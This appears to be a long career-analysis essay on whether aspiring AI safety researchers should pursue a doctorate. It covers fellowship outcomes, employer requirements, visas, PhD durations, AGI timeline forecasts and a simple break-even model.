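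MATS alumni most valued the people they met. For 72% of respondents, mentorship was either the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. One wrote that the greatest benefit was quickly absorbing how experienced alignment researchers think. Gleave wants doctoral students to learn this from their advisors, but at least some people can begin to learn it in a few months. Mentors with little time or experience were generally less helpful, as poor advisors are at universities.

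Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or after the programme, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. MATS also reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This suggests that the programme helped, but "possibly" is a weak answer, and people can't easily judge what they would otherwise have done. One respondent thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in a machine-learning job, which fits Gleave's view that companies are good places to learn engineering.

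A smaller follow-up looked at fellows who stayed for a four-month extension in 2024. Most had joined because they were just beginning to make progress when the main programme, then ten weeks long, ended. About 75% published their work in some form, as a paper, a blog post or code. MATS also surveyed or interviewed 18 people about five months after the extension ended. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were pursuing PhDs and three had not found employment.

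MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join a frontier AI company and did so. One person joined such a company, but not to work on safety. The sample is too small to say much about MATS graduates in 2026, but it shows that even promising fellows could struggle to find the jobs they wanted.

The Anthropic Fellows Program is more closely connected to a company. It began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, according to Anthropic, and has since grown to more than 200 fellows. Fellows now work for four months on questions that fit the company's research priorities. They do not need a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning.

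More than 65% of fellows have published work from the programme, and more than 35% of those in past cohorts later joined Anthropic full-time to work on safety. The programme is therefore a plausible route into the company for people it selects, but the 35% figure excludes applicants who were turned down. Anthropic says it has helped many more find full-time safety work elsewhere, but does not give a percentage.

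Anthropic's mentors propose projects, and fellows choose one to develop with them. Fellows can learn a lot about designing experiments this way, and the company is more likely to care about the results. But fellows may get less practice at coming up with their own research questions. Four months is also a short time to learn to build a research agenda, because a fellow might finish only one project and have no chance to find out whether their next idea is any better.

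### Why alumni records don't settle the argument

The success of a programme's alumni depends on whom it admits as well as what it teaches. Suppose a short programme admits 100 people, 70 of whom would have found safety jobs anyway. If 80 get such jobs, its success rate is 80%, but it has added only 10 people to the field. A doctoral programme might admit 100 students, 5 of whom would have worked on safety anyway. If 25 eventually do, its success rate is 25%, but it has added 20 people.

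Applicants also select themselves. People who apply to MATS already want to work on AI safety, while many computer science students do not. Some people choose a PhD because they want to become professors, and others because they couldn't get a safety job. Counting how many from each group later work in the field therefore doesn't separate the effect of training from the effects of goals and ability.

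The groups also overlap. Of the MATS alumni who answered the 2024 survey, 20% already had a PhD. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, is an alumnus of both MATS and the University of Tübingen. He said in Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus* that many of the foundations for his current work came from his time at Tübingen, but he has also said that Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS. Both statements may be true, so it would be misleading to count Apollo as a success for only MATS or only Tübingen.

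Timing makes comparisons harder still. If two people finish university together and one joins a company while the other starts a PhD, five years later the first might have several years of safety work to show, while the second is only just finishing training. It might take another five years to see which becomes the better research lead. If a university counts only its graduates while a short programme counts everyone who took part, the comparison also leaves out PhD students who quit, like Wehner.

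A fairer study would follow people who had offers from both a doctoral programme and a safety employer. It would record their experience and goals beforehand, include those who dropped out, and assess everyone after the same number of years. Experienced researchers could judge their research proposals without knowing how they had trained. People who chose the doctorate would still differ in some ways from those who chose the job.

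Short programmes could measure their effect more easily. MATS could compare the last few applicants it accepted with the first few it rejected, since the two groups would probably have similar abilities. If the accepted applicants later did much better, that would be good evidence that the programme made a difference, at least for people near the cut-off.

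## When employers ask for a doctorate

In 2026 most AI safety employers ask for proof that a candidate can do the work, and a PhD is only one way to provide it. They will usually accept someone who learned the same skills elsewhere. The main exception is universities, which need the doctorate itself as a credential.

### Universities and research institutes

*AI safety technical research career review* says that anyone who wants to be a professor will "definitely need a PhD". Someone who skips the doctorate therefore can't become one of the scarce safety advisors without going back for it. 80,000 Hours notes that the degree is also common, but not always necessary, in companies that do mathematical safety research.

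Research institutes can be more flexible. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, accepted a PhD or equivalent professional experience for a 2026 post that could involve language models or interpretability. Applicants also had to be eligible for security clearance.

### Scientists and engineers at Google DeepMind

AI companies have traditionally hired research scientists, who are roughly research leads, and research engineers, who contribute by building the software and running the experiments.

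In the comments on Gleave's 2024 post, one reader said DeepMind was the only company lab that required PhDs and had been loosening the rule. Another replied that the rule had only ever covered research scientists. But by April 2024, DeepMind was advertising even a research scientist role, *Research Scientist, Machine Learning, Scalable Alignment*, for people with a PhD in a technical field "or equivalent practical experience".

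In February 2025, Google DeepMind's safety team told applicants that engineers didn't need a PhD, and that scientists didn't need one if they could show comparable research skill. In 2026, the company's minimum requirements varied across four advertised posts: *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations*; *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training*; *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control*; and *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment*.

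| Post | Date | Minimum education | Other minimum requirements include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, safety mitigations | April 2026 | Bachelor's or equivalent experience; master's or PhD preferred | Five years of software development |
| Senior staff scientist, Gemini safety | June 2026 | PhD or equivalent experience | Six years in machine learning and language modelling; at least one scientific publication |
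| Scientist, loss of control | June 2026 | Bachelor's or equivalent experience | Two years of engineering; experience in frontier AI research and development |
| Engineer, AGI safety | July 2026 | Bachelor's or equivalent experience | Three years of software development, machine-learning engineering or research |

Google DeepMind generally no longer asks for a doctorate, even when hiring scientists. There may be exceptions, since one of its undated advertisements for a research scientist listed a PhD without offering experience as an alternative. A doctorate isn't always enough either, because a new PhD graduate who had never worked on frontier AI wouldn't meet the minimum requirements for the loss-of-control post.

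The two job titles are also becoming less distinct. In mid-2026, Google DeepMind's safety team, led by Rohin Shah, said it thought of its openings as a single role, "member of technical staff", in which some people lean towards science and others towards engineering. Some of its jobs don't require an experienced researcher, but all its researchers have to be fairly skilled engineers. Candidates can use AI coding agents in every engineering interview, and the team expects that most who choose not to will fail.

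### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had already merged the engineer and scientist titles in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment*, a job it advertised in June 2026 at $350,000 to $500,000 a year. It asked for a bachelor's degree or an equivalent mix of education, training and experience, and told candidates they did not need formal education credentials. The requirements were significant engineering experience, some experience of empirical AI research and some familiarity with safety. Having written research papers was an advantage.

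Other teams at Anthropic may put more weight on graduate degrees. For a job training models to be more honest and less harmful, the company listed a master's or PhD, "or equivalent experience", among the signs of a good fit.

One reader who replied to Gleave in 2024 said that OpenAI and Anthropic often hired people without PhDs. Most of these hires had an undergraduate degree, some had a master's, and a few had no degree.

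OpenAI's clearest recent statement about credentials concerns its Safety Fellowship, a pilot programme for outside researchers that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI (2026) said it would prioritise "research ability, technical judgment, and execution over specific credentials". In *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), Help Net Security took this to mean that applicants need no specific academic credential. That reading is fair, but a PhD graduate with several good papers would still find it easier to prove research ability.

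OpenAI asks its fellows to produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. They get a stipend, computing support and a mentor, but no access to the company's internal systems. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) compares the programme to Anthropic's fellowship, and neither requires a PhD. These terms are only weak evidence about permanent jobs, because a company risks less on a five-month fellow than on a new employee.

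### Nonprofits, governments and policy organisations

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, does not require a formal background or industry experience for its *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* role, and welcomes self-taught candidates. But it wants people who have fixed many painful problems in training models and have strong quantitative skills from work in areas such as statistical physics or dynamical systems. Many people learn those subjects in graduate school, so a doctorate could still help a candidate a great deal.

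Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, puts similar weight on finished work. Applicants for *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* on its alignment red team, which was hiring at every level from junior to principal, needed at least one substantial research project in AI safety or security, with experiments on frontier language models, and at least a year of professional programming. For another post, the institute wanted peer-reviewed publications at top machine-learning conferences or in journals. Doctoral students normally write such papers while working toward a thesis, but company engineers may have done equally good work that their employers never let them publish.

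The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Its terms differ sharply from one post to the next:

- For a research scientist to study AI systems in real-world settings, CAISI wanted experience of evaluating AI and a record of peer-reviewed papers.
- For a computer scientist to write technical guidelines, CAISI accepted a PhD, or three years of relevant graduate education, in place of work experience.
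- In another vacancy, NIST ruled out education altogether and judged candidates only on specialised experience, which could include volunteer work.

Academics applying to CAISI should also shorten their CVs, because its reviewers read only the first two pages. Citizenship is a bigger problem for foreign graduates. NIST required US citizenship for an AI research scientist post at CAISI, so a doctorate could not make a non-citizen eligible.

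Policy employers care more about knowledge of how government works than about a doctorate. Some public-sector jobs require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular qualification such as a law degree, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) concluded that one to three years of general policy experience is plenty to start having an impact. Senior governance research roles can require more experience. In 2026, Apollo Research was open to people from academia, industry or private practice, but wanted at least six years of work experience.

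Social scientists who want to do research at a company may find a doctorate more useful. In June 2026, Google DeepMind asked applicants for its *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research* post to have a PhD in a field such as political science, philosophy or law, or equivalent practical experience. It also wanted two years of AI research.

### What hiring managers say they lack

Job advertisements list minimum requirements but don't show how employers choose among the applicants who meet them. Interviews with hiring managers provide some evidence of this, but there are few of them, and most come from organisations that train or advise job seekers.

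In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that the best evidence for a candidate was having worked directly with the employer or having a strong endorsement from a colleague the employer trusted. Either counted for far more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Employers put little weight on ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant", and wanted detailed assessments from safety researchers whose standards they knew.

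A glowing letter from a respected security professor may mean little to a nonprofit that has never dealt with that professor. A student whose advisor works outside safety could therefore do a project with a safety researcher before graduating. In early 2025 about ten members of Google DeepMind's safety team were doing substantial outside mentoring, and over the previous year they had supervised around 50 people, who produced about 25 papers.

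MATS's interviewees described research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to find. This is the judgement that Gleave wants doctorates to teach. Some interviewees also complained that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. A doctorate is long enough to show the difference, provided that someone the employer trusts has observed the student.

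The 23 interviews were not a statistical survey, and MATS has an interest in the result because its own programme supplies the kind of reference employers said they wanted. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* supports the finding on independence, reporting that managers struggled most to find people who could lead work on their own and cared deeply about AI risk. It describes a research lead much like a successful academic, with publications, collaborations and recognised expertise. But it doesn't mention a degree, and the organisations accepted a strong record from outside AI safety.

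The 38 leaders of AI organisations who answered 80,000 Hours' 2025 survey found it hardest to hire excellent chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. A machine-learning doctorate does not put an applicant in any of these groups. The leaders also urged applicants to publish their work, including blog posts and small tools, to show employers what they can do. Neither 80,000 Hours nor MATS reports how managers would choose between a new PhD graduate and someone with five years of relevant work.

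Employers' needs are also changing. In early 2024, MATS conducted 31 interviews for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*. Safety teams at frontier AI companies mostly wanted experienced people who could get through a large backlog of experiments. University researchers wanted such people too, but they valued people who connect theory with experiments more than the companies did.

In late 2025, employers still preferred people who could run experiments quickly on an existing agenda. But most of the technical organisations MATS spoke to expected that within two years, people who create new research directions would become more valuable, because AI would do more of the routine work. If they are right, the skills a good doctorate teaches will be worth more. However, Shah told Wiblin in 2026 that demand was moving towards software engineering, though he thought conceptual ability and research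 taste still mattered. Interviewees in 2024 had also disagreed about future needs.

### Work visas

A degree can help with immigration even when the employer doesn't value it. The H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, normally requires a bachelor's degree or its equivalent. Congress allows 65,000 new H-1B visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with a master's or doctorate from an American university, so a doctorate has no advantage over a master's here. Universities and nonprofit research organisations can hire outside these limits, which makes a postdoctoral job easier to sponsor than one at a company.

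The EB-2 green card category covers people with an advanced degree, or a bachelor's and five years of increasingly responsible experience. The O-1 visa and the EB-1A green card are for people with "extraordinary ability" and have no degree requirement. Applicants can support their case with publications, awards and peer review experience, all of which a successful doctoral student may have.

Britain's Skilled Worker visa does not require a doctorate, but under the 2025 rules a PhD relevant to the job lowered the minimum salary. This could help a university or small nonprofit hire someone. It would make no difference at Anthropic, which advertised a London alignment post at £250,000 to £270,000. People with a British doctorate can also get a longer Graduate visa, which lets them work without a sponsor. It lasts three years, compared with 18 months for other graduates who apply from January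 2027.

Anthropic says it sponsors visas and keeps an immigration lawyer, but that it can't get a visa for every role and every candidate. A foreign applicant without a doctorate should therefore ask early which visa the company would sponsor.

### Senior researchers without a doctorate

Several well-known safety researchers have no PhD. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of interpretability, doesn't have an undergraduate degree either. Olah left university, began independent machine-learning research and eventually got an internship at Google Brain. Neel Nanda came to lead Google DeepMind's interpretability team without a doctorate. Catherine Olsson started a PhD on computational models of human vision at New York University but left for OpenAI, and later worked at Google Brain and Anthropic.

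*Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* names eight prominent researchers to illustrate different strengths. Paul Christiano, Alex Turner, Ethan Perez and Dan Hendrycks have doctorates, while Olah, Nanda, Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger do not. MATS chose these names as examples, so they don't show what share of all research leads have a doctorate. 80,000 Hours says the vast majority of research leads have a PhD, although contributors can also work their way up to that role, and the two roles have become less distinct at some large companies.

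Famous cases can't show a newcomer's chances, because nobody lists the people who tried the same thing and failed. Suppose 1,000 people skip the doctorate and 20 become research leads, while 100 people do a doctorate and 10 become leads. Skipping the doctorate produces twice as many success stories, but the success rate is 2%, compared with 10% for those who do one.

Some of those who succeeded without a PhD had also shown unusual ability beforehand. Daniel Ziegler left a machine-learning doctorate at Stanford that might have taken six years, spent six weeks preparing for an OpenAI interview and got the job. But he had already been able to win a place at Stanford, and 80,000 Hours notes that being someone who could get a PhD is itself a sign of being suited to the work.

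Newcomers also face more competition than Olah did. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships, now the usual way into the field, accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Gleave suggests exploring doctorates and engineering jobs at the same time, because the best offer of either kind is usually far better than a typical offer of the other.

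## The length of a degree and the pace of AI

Someone who starts a doctorate in autumn 2027 will probably finish between 2031 and 2033. Many people in AI safety expect AI to change enormously before then, and some think a PhD now takes too long to be worth starting. Whether they are right depends on how long the degree takes and on how long safety research by humans will keep mattering, which nobody knows.

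### How long students take

The median American who earned a computer science doctorate in 2024 had started the doctoral programme 5.7 years earlier, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex* from NCSES, the US government's statistics agency for science. The median was 6.8 years from the start of graduate school, which can include an earlier master's degree elsewhere, and 8.0 years from the bachelor's. The degree has barely shortened as progress in AI has sped up. Across science and engineering, the median time from the start of the doctoral programme was 5.7 years in 2014 and 5.6 in 2024, according to NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*.

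The best figures for Germany come from *Sprint oder Marathon?* (2021) ("Sprint or marathon?"), a report by the DFG, the country's main research funder. It covers 2,710 people in DFG-funded research groups who finished in 2018. The median time, measured from when students felt they had begun work on the thesis until the oral exam, was 51 months across all subjects and 60 months for the 181 people in computer science, systems and electrical engineering. The DFG also cites an earlier survey in which students starting out expected to finish about six months sooner than they did.

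British degrees are designed to be shorter than American ones. Oxford and York's safety centre both set a length of four years, though the typical student may take longer. British and German students also often have a master's degree before they start, so the difference from the United States is smaller than it looks.

| | Length | Finish if started in autumn 2021 | Finish if started in autumn 2027 |
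|---|---|---|---|
| United States (median) | 5.7 years | spring 2027 | spring 2033 |
| Germany (median) | 5 years | autumn 2026 | autumn 2032 |
| Oxford (deadline) | 4 years | autumn 2025 | autumn 2031 |

### What changed during one degree

Suppose a student began a five-year doctorate in autumn 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The student planned to catalogue the mistakes language models make in mathematical proofs, so that people would know when not to trust the models. This was a sensible safety topic when models often failed at simple arithmetic.

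The student finished in 2026. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) reports that by October of that year, large language models could produce a decent and sometimes excellent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help. It adds that successes alone don't show how many attempts failed. In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude had produced it in about six weeks, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) ("Young mathematicians lose heart, MIT mathematics survey finds"). Software has checked every line of the proof, which is about 17 million lines of computer code, but people have not yet had time to understand the argument.

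A thesis is more likely to stay useful if its topic doesn't depend on a weakness of current models. A catalogue of the errors models made in 2021 would now be mostly of historical interest. Research on how people can judge work they could not have produced themselves would have aged much better, and a proof of 17 million lines makes that question more urgent than it was in 2021.

The student could also have changed topic. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a PhD student in the US who had started in 2021 was early in the second year, while an Oxford student had less than three years left.

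Planning ahead is difficult even for experts. A month before the proof, Fields Medalist Terence Tao estimated that people and AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis together in about 2050, DeepTech reports. But his 2023 prediction that AI could be a reliable coauthor in mathematical research by 2026 proved accurate, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In March 2026, a doctoral student about to graduate advised younger mathematicians not to worry too much, but warned that the advice might be outdated by the time they read it (*Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI*, 2026).

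### Why a median date is a poor guide

People in AI safety use "timelines" to mean their probabilities for when transformative AI will arrive. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (March 2023), Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, argued that timelines should have little influence on whether someone does a PhD. He recommended thinking mainly about how well the person suits the particular doctorate.

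Lawsen used a forecast from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The forecasters gave a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, would arrive by July 2027, but only a 7% chance that it would arrive during 2027. They put 41% on dates after January 2029, then about six years away, and 11% on dates after 2050. They also put 9% on dates that had already passed without AGI.

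Lawsen then made the deliberately harsh assumption that all work after AGI would be worthless. Excluding the 9%, the chance that a researcher who waited six years would still start before AGI was 41/91, or 45%. The delay would be worthwhile if it made the researcher a little more than twice as effective. He did not trust the forecast enough to use this number directly. He thought people should spread their probabilities over a wider range of dates, which makes planning around a single date even less sensible.

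He also did not accept that a PhD is simply a delay. He compared it to an entry-level research job because students do research, citing Alex Turner's thesis and a paper that Collin Burns co-wrote in the second year of a PhD. American students, however, may spend much of their first two years in classes. People who take a job instead also spend their first years learning. Some careers require a doctorate, so skipping it may lead to a different career rather than to the same one sooner.

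Lawsen accepted that very short timelines still count against a doctorate. If AGI comes soon, it will probably come from scaling up current methods, and academics find it harder than company staff to work on the most advanced models. A student's research may therefore be least useful when timelines are shortest. He also thought it was a mistake to start a PhD without first checking whether one could go straight into AI safety work.

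One reader replied that this shows personal fit matters but doesn't show that timelines are irrelevant. If most people's timelines have shortened, the reader argued, the field should probably have fewer doctoral students, so each applicant should need a better fit to justify starting. Lawsen doubted that it makes sense to decide first how many people should do what. But the reader's point doesn't depend on setting those numbers, because an applicant who was only just suited to a PhD when AGI seemed 30 years away has a weaker case for starting one if AGI now seems five years away.

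Another reader thought Lawsen had left out the main reasons for urgency. AI safety was growing by perhaps 40% a year, so a researcher who joined early would enter a much smaller field than one who joined later. The reader estimated that the field would still be growing by 10–20% or more a year when the danger arrived, which would make a year of work on building the field worth three to ten times as much now as in ten years. Growth of 10% a year gives a factor of 2.6 over a decade and 20% gives 6.2, so a factor of ten would need about 26%. The reader also pointed out that some research has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people working for one year would achieve much less than ten people working for ten years.

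Lawsen replied that other omissions favour later work. Researchers will have a better idea of what AGI looks like just before it arrives, and experienced leads may become more valuable as the field fills with beginners who need direction. The reader agreed that these were good points. *"Endgame Safety" for AGI* rejects a stronger version of the first point, that safety work should wait because later researchers will obviously be in a better position. A clearer view of a problem in the last year before AGI won't be enough if the problem takes ten years to solve.

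### How much better the training must make someone

Gleave's 2024 post led to a similar argument. Gleave thought it took about five years to become a research lead, so the investment looked unattractive if transformative AI was likely within five years. With ten years, the new lead would still have about five to contribute. A commenter objected that this treats "within ten years" as "in about ten years". AI that will arrive within ten years could arrive next year, and someone who spends the first five years training may miss the chance to help.

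Another commenter answered that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future. If a PhD made someone's research three times as good, doing that research for half as long could still be the better choice. The commenter thought a factor of three was plausible because a few researchers produce much of the value in a field. But for people motivated by existential risk, the commenter opposed doctorates that don't directly contribute to alignment.

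A simple model can test this. Suppose that direct work produces one unit of value a year for as long as safety research matters, and that the chance it still matters halves every H years (the half-life). The degree takes T years. Research is worth p times as much as direct work during the degree and m times as much afterwards.

The chance that research still matters when the degree ends is s = 2^(−T/H). Because the chance falls at a constant rate, s is also the share of a direct career's expected value that comes after year T. The remaining share, 1 − s, comes during the years that the degree would take up. If the whole direct career counts as 1, the degree wins when

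p(1 − s) + m·s > 1.

For a five-year degree and a half-life of ten years, s is 0.71. A student who produces nothing useful during the degree gives up 29% of the value of a direct career, and must be 1.41 times as effective afterwards to make up for it. If the student's research during the degree is worth half as much as direct work, being 1.21 times as effective is enough.

| Half-life (H) | Share of value after year 5 (s) | Break-even m if p = 0 | Break-even m if p = 0.5 |
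|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 31% | 3.17 | 2.09 |
| 5 years | 50% | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 10 years | 71% | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| 20 years | 84% | 1.19 | 1.09 |

The commenter's factor of three would justify a five-year degree at any half-life above about 3.2 years, or 2.2 years if p is 0.5. But the commenter offered three only as an illustration, and nobody has measured m. The length of the degree matters more when the half-life is short. With a half-life of three years and p at 0.5, a four-year degree needs an m of 1.76, while one of 5.7 years needs 2.37. With a half-life of ten years, the required values are 1.16 and 1.24.

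The model also supports Lawsen's warning about medians, because two people with the same median date can have good reasons to make different choices. Suppose someone thinks the half-life is equally likely to be 2 years or 20. Research then has a 50% chance of no longer mattering within about 5.2 years. But most of the useful years of work are in the long case, so 78% of the expected value comes after year five, and the break-even m is 1.28 if p is 0. Someone with the same median but a constant half-life would need an m of 1.95.

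This result assumes that a year of work is worth the same in both cases. The reader who stressed urgency thought that a small field could have more impact if AI came soon, and that people should act as if timelines were shorter than they expect. If a year of work in the short case were worth ten times as much, the break-even m would rise from 1.28 to 1.97.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from the research nonprofit Forethought, questions whether people can have more impact by focusing on scenarios where transformative AI comes very soon. In those scenarios, Forethought expects no major US government investment in safety research and no binding international agreements. It expects safety organisations to be fairly rich from investments in AI companies but probably unable to spend most of the money effectively in time. If transformative AI comes later, more people may be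 willing to listen to researchers, and there may be more ways to use their findings.

The answer also depends on personal circumstances. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* argues that many newcomers lack the research experience to make much difference if AGI comes soon. It suggests writing down one's probabilities for AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042, a plan for each date, and how much good each plan would do, then following the plan with the highest probability times impact.

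Suppose a new graduate gives the three dates probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and rates the impact of the plans at 1, 3 and 6. The products are 0.3, 1.2 and 1.8, so the graduate should prepare for 2042, perhaps with a doctorate. An experienced engineer with the same timelines might rate the plans at 10, 6 and 6. The products are 3.0, 2.4 and 1.8, so the engineer should take a job now. The exercise only works if people estimate their impact honestly. A graduate who thinks only about research may forget that a job in policy or communications could be useful within months.

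### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is that people also learn in jobs. It holds a direct worker's value at 1 forever, but someone with five years at a good safety organisation should be much better than a beginner. If direct work doubled a person's effectiveness by year five, with no gain before then, the doctoral graduate would need an m of 2.21 instead of 1.21, for a half-life of ten years and p of 0.5, so the PhD would have to improve a person more than the job does.

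Growth in the field would also raise the break-even m. If the value of a year's work fell by a factor of 1.1 every year because more people were doing it, the break-even m in the same case would be 1.64, and with a factor of 1.2 it would be 2.26. These increases are larger than the effect of many disagreements about timelines, although the value of experienced leads, which Lawsen raises, could offset some of them.

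The model also assumes that careers last forever. This hardly matters with a half-life of three years, because almost none of the value comes after retirement. But with a half-life of 20 years, limiting the career to 40 years raises the break-even m from 1.19 to 1.27 if p is 0. Finally, the model assumes every student finishes and nobody leaves early for something better.

### Forecasts in late 2026

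On 25 November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg has used this term for an AI agent that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do.

Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* in October 2026. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists. One test he has proposed is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. Most people could not pass that test, so a system could count as Minimal AGI well before it met Hassabis's standard.

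Neither forecast is about when human safety research will stop mattering, which is what H measures. If it stopped mattering as soon as Minimal AGI arrived, Legg's estimate would imply a half-life of about nine months. A five-year doctorate that produced nothing useful along the way would then have to make a student more than 100 times as effective to be worthwhile, so anyone who believes this would have good reason not to start one.

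This estimate assumes that research matters only until AGI arrives, and treats two to three years as Hassabis's median forecast for its arrival. The break-even m would then be between 3.2 and 5.7 if the student's p is 0, and between 2.1 and 3.3 if it is 0.5. On that forecast, a student who started in autumn 2027 would be entering the second or third year when AGI arrived.

Human research could remain useful after AGI, because people may still need to decide which AI systems to trust and what evidence is enough. Lawsen thought work done after AGI would probably have some value, especially under Metaculus's definition of AGI. But research by junior staff and students could also lose its value before AGI, if AI systems became better than them at designing and running safety experiments. An applicant's decision therefore depends on both possibilities as well as on when AGI arrives.

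Legg and Hassabis may know about research that outsiders haven't seen. They also help run a company that is trying to build AGI, which might make them more optimistic about its progress.

The case for a doctorate is much stronger if timelines are longer. In Forethought's medium scenario, AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2035. An American who started in 2027 and took the median time to finish would have about two and a half years to work before then, and an Oxford graduate about four. Someone who thinks safety research has an even chance of still mattering in 20 years would need a gain from the doctorate of only 9–19%, before allowing for what they would have learned in a job. Even in early 2023, when Metaculus's median forecast for AGI was 2027, its forecasters gave about a one in nine chance that AGI would not arrive before 2050.

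### What leaving early can and can't do

A student can leave a PhD if timelines shorten or a better job comes up, as Wehner did. Lawsen noted that leaving a doctorate is easier than starting one. Someone who decides in January to do a PhD usually can't begin until the autumn of the following year.

A student who keeps an eye on other options doesn't have to commit to all five years of a PhD. This often favours starting while unsure, and it makes the five-year figure in the model too pessimistic.

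But *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* warns that leaving a program early may upset the advisor and harm the safety community. A professor who has lost two safety students to AI companies may hesitate to take a third, and safety advisors are already scarce. A foreign student who leaves may lose the right to stay in the country. Someone who later wants to return will have to compete for a place again, now that philanthropic funders have withdrawn most of their stipends.

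An American student who leaves after two or three years may at least have a master's degree. In 2024, 53% of new computer science PhDs had earned a master's at the same university, according to NCSES.

Leaving also makes less sense as the degree goes on. With a half-life of three years and p at 0.5, the break-even m falls from 2.09 before the start of a five-year degree to 1.50 with three years left and 1.13 with one year left. These figures assume that all the benefit of the training comes at the end. A student who has already learned most of what the degree can teach has less to gain by staying, except for the credential.

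The option to leave is of little use if the change comes without warning. Lawsen pointed out that if timelines shorten because AGI has arrived, it is too late to switch, whereas news that AI is further away than expected leaves plenty of time to act. He thought this was a reason to behave as if timelines were short. A student can reduce the problem by deciding in advance what would make them leave, such as an AI system that can complete their thesis experiments unaided, and reviewing this every few months.

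Some people leave a doctorate without planning to. The DFG followed more than 4,000 people who began doctorates in its research groups in 2012, and by 2018 it could confirm that 76% had finished. Some of the others were probably still writing, but starting a doctorate does not guarantee finishing it.

### Apprenticeship when AI does research

New doctoral students have traditionally learned by doing small jobs for senior students, such as searching the literature, running a baseline experiment or checking a step in a proof. AI can now do much of this work, so a senior student with a coding agent has less reason to give it to a beginner, who also has less reason to do it by hand.

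AI can also help students learn faster. If an AI agent could test an idea in two weeks instead of the six months Gleave expects, a student could see 13 results in those six months and would depend less on an advisor's predictions. This won't work for every project, because some experiments are limited by computing power rather than labour. The student will also learn little from 13 failures without working out why each one failed.

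AI may also learn to choose research problems, the skill that a good doctorate is supposed to teach. Etingof and Gerovitch think mathematicians will still have to set questions and decide which matter, even if AI becomes so strong at research that human help makes little difference. They accept that AI may eventually be better at this too. *Math after AI* (2026) says more bluntly that readers who believe AI is inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories will be disappointed. The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected people who create research directions to become more valuable within two years. That is encouraging for someone about to graduate, but it is weak evidence about what employers will value in 2032.

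Papers may also become weaker evidence of a student's ability. If an AI system can produce a good result in an hour, a publication no longer shows that its author could have done the work. Etingof and Gerovitch want universities to rely less on papers when hiring mathematicians and training graduate students, and more on talks, discussion, oral exams and collaborative work. Employers in AI safety may also start to give papers less weight. If they do, a doctorate under an advisor who works closely with students and can describe how they think would keep more of its value than one that mainly produces a list of papers.

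The best evidence of how young researchers are reacting to AI comes from mathematics. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports anonymous answers from graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions, given before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. There were 268 responses, according to DeepTech. Nearly 70% of respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and over three-quarters said the speed of AI progress was reducing their motivation to do research.

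More than half of those who used AI in their research disliked doing so. DeepTech reports that about 17% of all respondents were paying $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, mostly because they feared falling behind in the race to publish. The subscription would take up 6% of a $40,000 annual stipend.

The survey probably overstates the discouragement. It began as a questionnaire within one department and spread from there, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Respondents were asked whether their probability of staying in academic mathematics had changed (Romero, 2026, *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reproduces part of the question), so someone who went from 95% to 90% would count the same as someone who had decided to quit.

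Young scientists' plans can also change quickly for reasons other than AI. Powell (2026) reports in *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* that in March 2025, a third of surveyed American biomedical researchers who had planned academic careers no longer expected to have one. The cause was uncertainty about government policy, including research funding. The mathematicians answered after more than a year of similar uncertainty, so AI may not explain all of their pessimism.

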